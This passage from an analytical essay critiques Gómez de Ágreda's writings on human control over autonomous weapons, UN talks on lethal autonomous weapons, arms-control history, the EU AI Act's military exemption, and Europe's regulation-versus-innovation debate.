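Formally the officer decides, but the arrangement fails all three of the tests in *Más que robots asesinos*. The human decision must come at the ethically significant moment, it must rest on criteria that the system itself hasn't biased, and the person must have enough time. Keeping a "man in the loop" isn't enough unless these conditions are met. *Inteligencia artificial, sistema de armas y control humano* similarly argues that people are losing control in their everyday dealings with such systems rather than to fully autonomous machines.

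Gómez de Ágreda accepts that the right moment for the human decision may come well before the shot. From then on the system works like a fire-and-forget missile, ideally with some way for the operator or the machine to cancel if circumstances change. This suits air defence, where an officer who switches on a ship's guns for a certain area and number of hours has made a real decision, and the targets are missiles rather than people. It suits the list of 100 people badly, because approving the criteria in the morning isn't the same as deciding about a particular man in the afternoon. In that case the chance to cancel would have to be real, which again takes time.

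*Hacia un marco ético para las guerras algorítmicas* (2025), a TELOS article by another writer, describes an approach that holds the commander who deploys an autonomous weapon responsible for its effects, even if the commander did not trigger the lethal action. It also raises the question of what happens to that principle when events move too fast for anyone to intervene. Gómez de Ágreda proposes assigning responsibility clearly at every stage of design, development and use, so that commanders are less tempted to offload their own functions onto algorithms.

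Gómez de Ágreda doesn't say how to divide responsibility, and if everyone holds a share, each person can blame someone else. It would have to be divided by what each person controlled. The designers would answer for the error rate they promised, the commander for the criteria and the pace, and the officer for any warning there was time to notice. By that standard, the officer with 15 seconds would carry little of the blame and the commander most of it.

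### Interfaces and synthetic data

The officer in the example knows that the recommendation came from a machine, but Gómez de Ágreda expects this to become less clear as the invisible interfaces he predicted in his TELOS essay reach the battlefield. A screen on a desk keeps the synthetic somewhat separate from the real. When a visor outlines a figure in red, the soldier sees an enemy rather than a recommendation, and people question advice more readily than what they see. He asks how much responsibility someone can bear for acting on perceptions that a computer has edited. He also asks what natural abilities soldiers will have lost by the time they leave the service and hand back the equipment.

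The data behind the picture may be wrong for several reasons. An army's system may draw on a poor selection of data or process it badly. An adversary may plant false information. A force may also come to believe its own propaganda after sympathetic audiences repeat and embellish it. In *Tecnología y guerra* he says the greatest danger comes from subtle changes to a real scene, and that a forgery only has to convince the person who sees it until they make an irreversible decision. With 15 seconds per target, even a crude forgery might be enough, so time pressure makes every other weakness worse.

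As a historical example of self-deception, he writes that Japan's Total War Research Institute built a simulation of the naval war against the United States that always ended in Japanese victory, because it kept refloating sunken battleships. He adds that nobody relied on the results, probably because its makers knew about the trick. He seems to have merged two events. The institute's 1941 exercise forecast Japan's defeat. In the navy's war games before the Battle of Midway in 1942, the presiding officer put a sunken aircraft carrier back into play. The true story is less comforting than his version, because the people in the room knew about the trick and the navy still went ahead with the operation, losing four carriers.

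### Military limits in civilian life

At the end of *Más que robots asesinos*, Gómez de Ágreda suggests that if countries could agree on universal criteria for preserving human agency in military systems, those criteria could later serve civilian life. The EU AI Act exempts military systems, but he thinks "military-grade" applications are very likely to reach civilian users anyway, as cyber tools have, because they need little physical infrastructure and are easy to sell. He expects the military to drive the next advances in these systems, and thinks the limits reached on the battlefield will probably set the ethical level of civilian ones.

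The last prediction could turn out badly. He says that conflicts have always favoured risky options, and an army that accepts 15-second approvals would set a very low standard for everyone else. Eight months earlier he also wrote that innovation now mostly moves from civilian life to the military, which would make the armed forces an odd place to set the limits first.

His three criteria also suit courts, though. A judge deciding whether to release a prisoner gets the same kind of recommendation as the officer and is just as reluctant to contradict it, but has hours or days to decide and can ask for evidence that the software wasn't given. A court could adopt the criteria now, without waiting for armies to agree on them.

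## Regulation, ethics codes and Europe's position

### Limits instead of a ban

Gómez de Ágreda's conditions for a real human decision have little force unless somebody imposes them, and in February 2020 he expected no quick help from governments. When Sandra Várez González asked him whether any legal or moral mechanism controlled autonomous weapons, he said there was none. A United Nations working group had been meeting twice a year to seek a binding agreement, but it was stuck on definitions and kept avoiding decisions that would limit the weapons' development.

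Gómez de Ágreda said history teaches that armies have ended up using every weapon ever developed. People might have moral reservations at first, but he thought these would count for very little against the advantages of autonomous weapons. In the answer that Fundación Pablo VI reprints, he mentioned the medieval ban on crossbows as a failure and concluded that a ban on autonomous weapons was the wrong debate. He said the realistic debate was about regulation and limits on use.

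His conclusion doesn't follow from the history alone. If armies use whatever gives them an advantage, they will also break any limits that stop them from doing so. He needs another reason to think they would accept limits. A plausible one, which he didn't give, is that an army gives up much less under a limit than under a ban. A commander who may use an autonomous weapon only inside a marked area for six hours still gets most of its value, and already has good reasons to keep it away from friendly troops.

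### What earlier bans achieved

The claim about every weapon is false as it stands. In 1995 governments agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. Such weapons already existed, and a Chinese manufacturer was offering one for export, but no army is confirmed to have used one on any scale in war. The hydrogen bomb is another exception. Countries have had it since the 1950s and have never dropped one on an enemy, even without a ban, though a strategist might answer that deterrence is a kind of use.

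Chemical weapons fit his sentence better, because armies used gas on a huge scale in the First World War, long before the 1993 convention outlawed it. But that only shows the ban came late. By July 2023 the convention's members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. Syria's government still killed civilians with sarin in 2017, four years after joining, but the treaty has made these weapons much rarer than they would be if every army stocked them.

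Landmines are the hardest case for him, because governments tried limits on use first. In 1996 they agreed on rules about where armies could lay anti-personnel mines and how long these could stay active. Campaigners and a group of countries led by Canada thought the rules too weak, and in 1997 they agreed on a separate treaty that banned the mines completely. More than 160 countries joined it, far more than accepted the 1996 limits, and they destroyed tens of millions of stored mines. The United States, Russia and China did not join.

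In *El papel de la regulación tecnológica en un mundo de convulsiones geopolíticas*, Gómez de Ágreda (2025) notes that Poland had announced it intended to leave the landmine treaty, and that the Baltic states and Finland apparently meant to do the same to defend their borders with Russia. All five countries, which had accepted the ban when an invasion seemed unlikely, gave formal notice of withdrawal that summer because they thought they might need the mines.

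Autonomous weapons are also harder to ban than any of these. Blinding lasers offered armies little they couldn't achieve in other ways, whereas a drone that keeps working when the enemy jams its radio link is extremely useful. An inspector can recognise a mine or a shell full of sarin, but autonomy depends largely on software, and the same drone may wait for a pilot's order or attack by itself depending on its program. So his historical generalisation fails, but he can still argue that autonomous weapons are too useful and too hard to identify for a complete ban to work.

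He also makes the choice starker than it needs to be. Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross has asked governments to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects the user can't predict, and to restrict the rest by type of target, area and duration. The restrictions closely resemble his own 2024 proposal for designers. His argument from dignity also supports the prohibition. If it is wrong to let a program decide to kill a person, it is still wrong inside a marked area for six hours, but a rule that only limits the time and place would permit it.

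### The Geneva talks

The UN negotiations have moved slowly enough to justify his pessimism. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, to which governments also attached the ban on blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Before the November 2026 conference, seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed opening negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but without the commitment to binding rules that Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted.

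About 100 countries had supported binding rules within a short time. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, Reuters reported in The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) describes a compromise that gives countries two years to suggest regulations, which could be legally binding or optional. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called this a significant achievement but admitted that the glass might be half empty.

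This outcome counts against Gómez de Ágreda in one respect. He had called regulation the realistic alternative to a ban, but the countries that blocked agreement in Geneva opposed binding rules in general, so they would also have opposed a treaty that only limited use. Limits may still be easier to obtain than a ban, but nearly seven years after he recommended them, governments have not agreed on any binding ones.

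Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate among themselves, as supporters of the landmine treaty did. In his 2025 article, Gómez de Ágreda discusses a related trend, "minilateralism", in which a few countries agree on one specific aim without committing to anything else. He worries that such groups become tribal and make global agreement harder. The landmine treaty is a good counterexample, since it started with a group of willing countries and spread to most of the world. But a treaty without the United States, Russia and Israel would leave out some of the main producers of autonomous weapons, and their armies would go on using them.

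Gómez de Ágreda overstates the decline of arms control when he writes that countries have abandoned or failed to renew practically all non-proliferation treaties. His source is a news report on the collapse of agreements between Washington and Moscow, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is still in force, with about 190 members.

### Ethics codes and pressure from citizens

In 2020 Várez González also asked who should lead the control of technology, given that China and Russia have ethical codes very different from those of Europe and the United States. Gómez de Ágreda replied that the internet was fragmenting because each country wanted to extend its sovereignty into digital space, so he expected no global regulation in the short term. He added that ethics codes often hide an unwillingness to regulate by law and become "mere propaganda declarations".

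Five years later, he used the Geneva talks as an example. Governments at the talks agreed in 2019 on eleven principles for the design, development and use of lethal autonomous weapons. He blames the international political climate for their failure to turn the principles into a treaty. He had not mentioned the principles in the interview, which took place only a few months after the agreement.

But some codes do lead to laws. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted AI principles in 2019, and García Mexía (2025), in *IA, Europa, España y el dilema regulación-innovación*, describes them as an immediate source of the EU's regulation, which was binding five years later. A better test of a code is whether anyone with the power to legislate intends to build on it, as the EU did but the military powers in Geneva did not.

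Gómez de Ágreda expected little from governments, so he put his hope in pressure from citizens who understood the value of their data. The best evidence that this can work comes from his 2025 article, which describes how Max Schrems, an Austrian, challenged the transfer of Europeans' personal data to the United States. The EU's highest court struck down the transatlantic data agreement Safe Harbour in 2015 and its successor, Privacy Shield, in July 2020, five months after the interview.

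Gómez de Ágreda finds it far from reassuring that both cases began with a private citizen and not with the institutions responsible for protecting people's data. He also notes that American companies never had to interrupt their business. Schrems could win only because Europe already had privacy laws that a court could apply, so public pressure needs legislation to be effective. Public pressure over weapons would have to take a different form, because understanding the value of their browsing history doesn't give people any particular means of stopping an army from buying a drone. The landmine campaigners, who lobbied governments directly, are a better model.

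### Technology without a single leader

In a 2025 article for a Spanish journal of privacy and digital law, in an issue on innovation and its obstacles, Gómez de Ágreda argues that technology developed linearly for two centuries, without disruption. Technical standards lasted a long time, and only a small part of the population had to adapt at any moment. One power generally led and could be confident of staying ahead. He says digital technology now changes much faster and spreads through society sooner, and China has become a rival centre, so countries have to find a new balance.

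His account makes the history look much smoother than it was. Railways and electricity disrupted whole economies, and Germany and the United States were both overtaking British industry by 1900. His argument depends on the more recent past. American companies dominated the early internet, and their leadership produced a system of governance that he thinks nobody could reproduce today. He dates the break to the late 2010s, when Xi Jinping was consolidating power and Donald Trump was in his first term. In 2018, during the dispute over the Chinese company Huawei's role in 5G mobile networks, the United States began restrictions on trade and technology that have kept growing.

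Standards matter in this contest because a country that builds its networks to one side's specifications will find it easier to buy that side's equipment later, and expensive to switch. Gómez de Ágreda compares the two powers to planetary systems, each trying to draw as many users as possible into its orbit, and warns that the world may end up with two parallel sets of technology. Since both powers treat the competition as zero-sum, he sees little chance of universal rules. In 2020 he had blamed this on every country's wish for digital sovereignty, but by 2025 he was putting more weight on the rivalry between the two powers.

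He also describes regulation as a weapon and coins the term "regulationfare" for it, which he writes with a question mark. His main examples are American laws from 2022 that used subsidies to bring chip factories and other strategic industries to the United States. The laws targeted China but hurt allies such as South Korea and Taiwan, whose economies depend on those industries. In his view, they also let Beijing pose as the defender of free trade. He considers the West's departure from its own values at least as dangerous as China's rise.

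He is calmer than many writers on AI about the speed of its development. Whoever develops the next generation of a technology can reshape the market, but he thinks the larger gains go to whoever applies it best. The British invented the tank, and the Germans later perfected its use. He concludes that no country is likely to get out of reach, even in the short term, and that fears of an adversary's supremacy or of a "singularity", a runaway growth in machine intelligence, have very little basis. The tank is a poor guide to the likelihood of a singularity, because tanks couldn't help design better tanks, while AI already does part of the work of AI research. An early lead in AI could therefore grow in a way that a lead in tanks could not.

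### The AI Act and its military exclusion

The EU AI Act is the most ambitious product of Europe's approach. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and puts strict duties, including human oversight, on high-risk systems in areas such as employment, education and justice. García Mexía puts the maximum fine for a prohibited practice at €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

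The Act exempts systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private company. If a company sells the same image-recognition software to an army and to the police, the Act applies to the police version. The Act requires software that advises a judge on a prisoner's release to allow for effective human oversight, but does not require this of software that recommends people as targets for an air strike. In the preamble, the legislators explain that international law is the more appropriate framework for lethal force. That leaves regulating it to forums such as the Geneva talks.

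Gómez de Ágreda doesn't mention this exclusion in the 2025 article. He also writes, mistakenly, that American pressure had delayed the Act's entry into force, which he places at the beginning of May 2025. The Act had been in force since 1 August 2024. The newspaper report he cites was about a delay to the code of practice for general-purpose AI models, a voluntary document that helps developers comply with the Act. The error makes American pressure look more effective than it was, because delaying a code is much easier than delaying a law.

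The Act takes effect in stages. The prohibitions have applied since February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. The original timetable set August 2026 for most of the rest, and August 2027 for high-risk systems built into products that other EU laws already regulate. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, to December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for systems built into those products. The proposal fits Gómez de Ágreda's broader observation that short-term practical considerations were finding support in Brussels.

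### Strength before rules

In 2020 Gómez de Ágreda said that Europe was in a marginal position, though it remained the reference for regulation and an ethical model "to emulate (though not to follow)", apparently meaning that others admired its principles without adopting them. He said it supplied talent to other countries' industries and rules to the whole world, but foreign powers had cannibalised its own industry. He thought Europe could contribute a great deal if it was united, but was only a market to exploit while it was divided.

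He keeps this diagnosis in 2025 but is less confident that the rules can survive without the industry. He now writes that Europe's ability to defend and spread its values depends on its strength, which can no longer draw on unlimited prestige. He describes a double loss. If a European company follows strict rules on training data and a foreign rival doesn't, the rival may build the better product, and Europe loses the business. European hospitals and ministries may then buy that product, and Europe also loses the values its rules were supposed to protect.

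Europe could avoid the second loss. The AI Act covers foreign companies that sell in the EU, so Europe can refuse a product that breaks its rules. Gómez de Ágreda would answer that a refusal is hard to sustain without an alternative. He writes that Europe negotiates from a very weak position because it has no models to replace the American or Chinese ones, and that delay makes it more dependent while the companies keep collecting data and improving their products.

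Gómez de Ágreda wants to keep regulation but simplify it. He draws on the 2024 reports on the European economy by the former Italian prime ministers Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi, and favours a single European regulator and mergers among telecoms companies. He notes that Europe has around a hundred operators, compared with three in the United States and four or five in China. He also wants to keep strengthening ties with the United States because, he says, the Atlantic will always be narrower than the Pacific. His aim is the same as in 2020, for Europe to be relevant without giving up its values, but he now sees economic strength as a condition for it.

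García Mexía, a lawyer who edits the journal, blames regulation much more. He accepts that public intervention is essential, but argues that the EU will not compete with the United States and China if it stays focused on rules. Of 147 EU start-ups that reached a billion-dollar valuation between 2008 and 2021, 40 moved abroad, 32 of them to the United States. He reports that 60% of European companies see regulation as an obstacle to investment. He wants courts and regulators to interpret existing law in a way more open to innovation, and prefers separate rules for each sector, as in Switzerland.

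His figures show that Europe is behind, but not that regulation is the reason. He counts 61 significant AI models from the United States in 2023, 21 from the EU and 15 from China. The start-ups left before the AI Act existed, and he himself calls differences in investment the key, which suggests that strict rules are not the main obstacle. California, his other example of restraint, has since passed an AI law. Its governor vetoed a broad safety bill in 2024 but signed a narrower one on the most advanced models in September 2025.

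Bouza García (2025), a political scientist at the Autonomous University of Madrid, argues in *La construcción del dilema entre innovación-regulación* that technology companies helped to construct the supposed choice between regulation and innovation, and that they gain from it. He studied what companies and other organisations told the EU in consultations on digital rules and disinformation. The large platforms seldom rejected regulation outright, but asked for flexible rules that preserved the incentive to innovate. Even some of their opponents came to share this position. Among the proposals on using technology against disinformation, he counted 19 optimistic statements and 11 critical ones.

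Those numbers are small, and agreement with a company doesn't prove its influence. His account of the AI code of practice is stronger evidence. About 1,000 participants took part, but the developers of AI models also had workshops with the drafting chairs. The third draft, in March 2025, softened the assessment of systemic risks and let companies reject an outside evaluator who might threaten their trade secrets. Reporters Without Borders left the process. But the Commission kept the final say, and the code supplements a law with heavy fines, so it is more than the propaganda Gómez de Ágreda had in mind in 2020.

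Bouza García's argument exposes a weak point in the 2025 article. Gómez de Ágreda infers that European law is a barrier to growth because the American companies are profitable and their business models conflict with it. But a rule that cuts a dominant platform's profits may help its smaller competitors, which is the stated purpose of the EU's Digital Markets Act. He then asks whether Europe should want such unbridled growth. That question deserves more space than he gives it, because the strength he wants for Europe could come from rules that open markets to European companies, not only from fewer rules.
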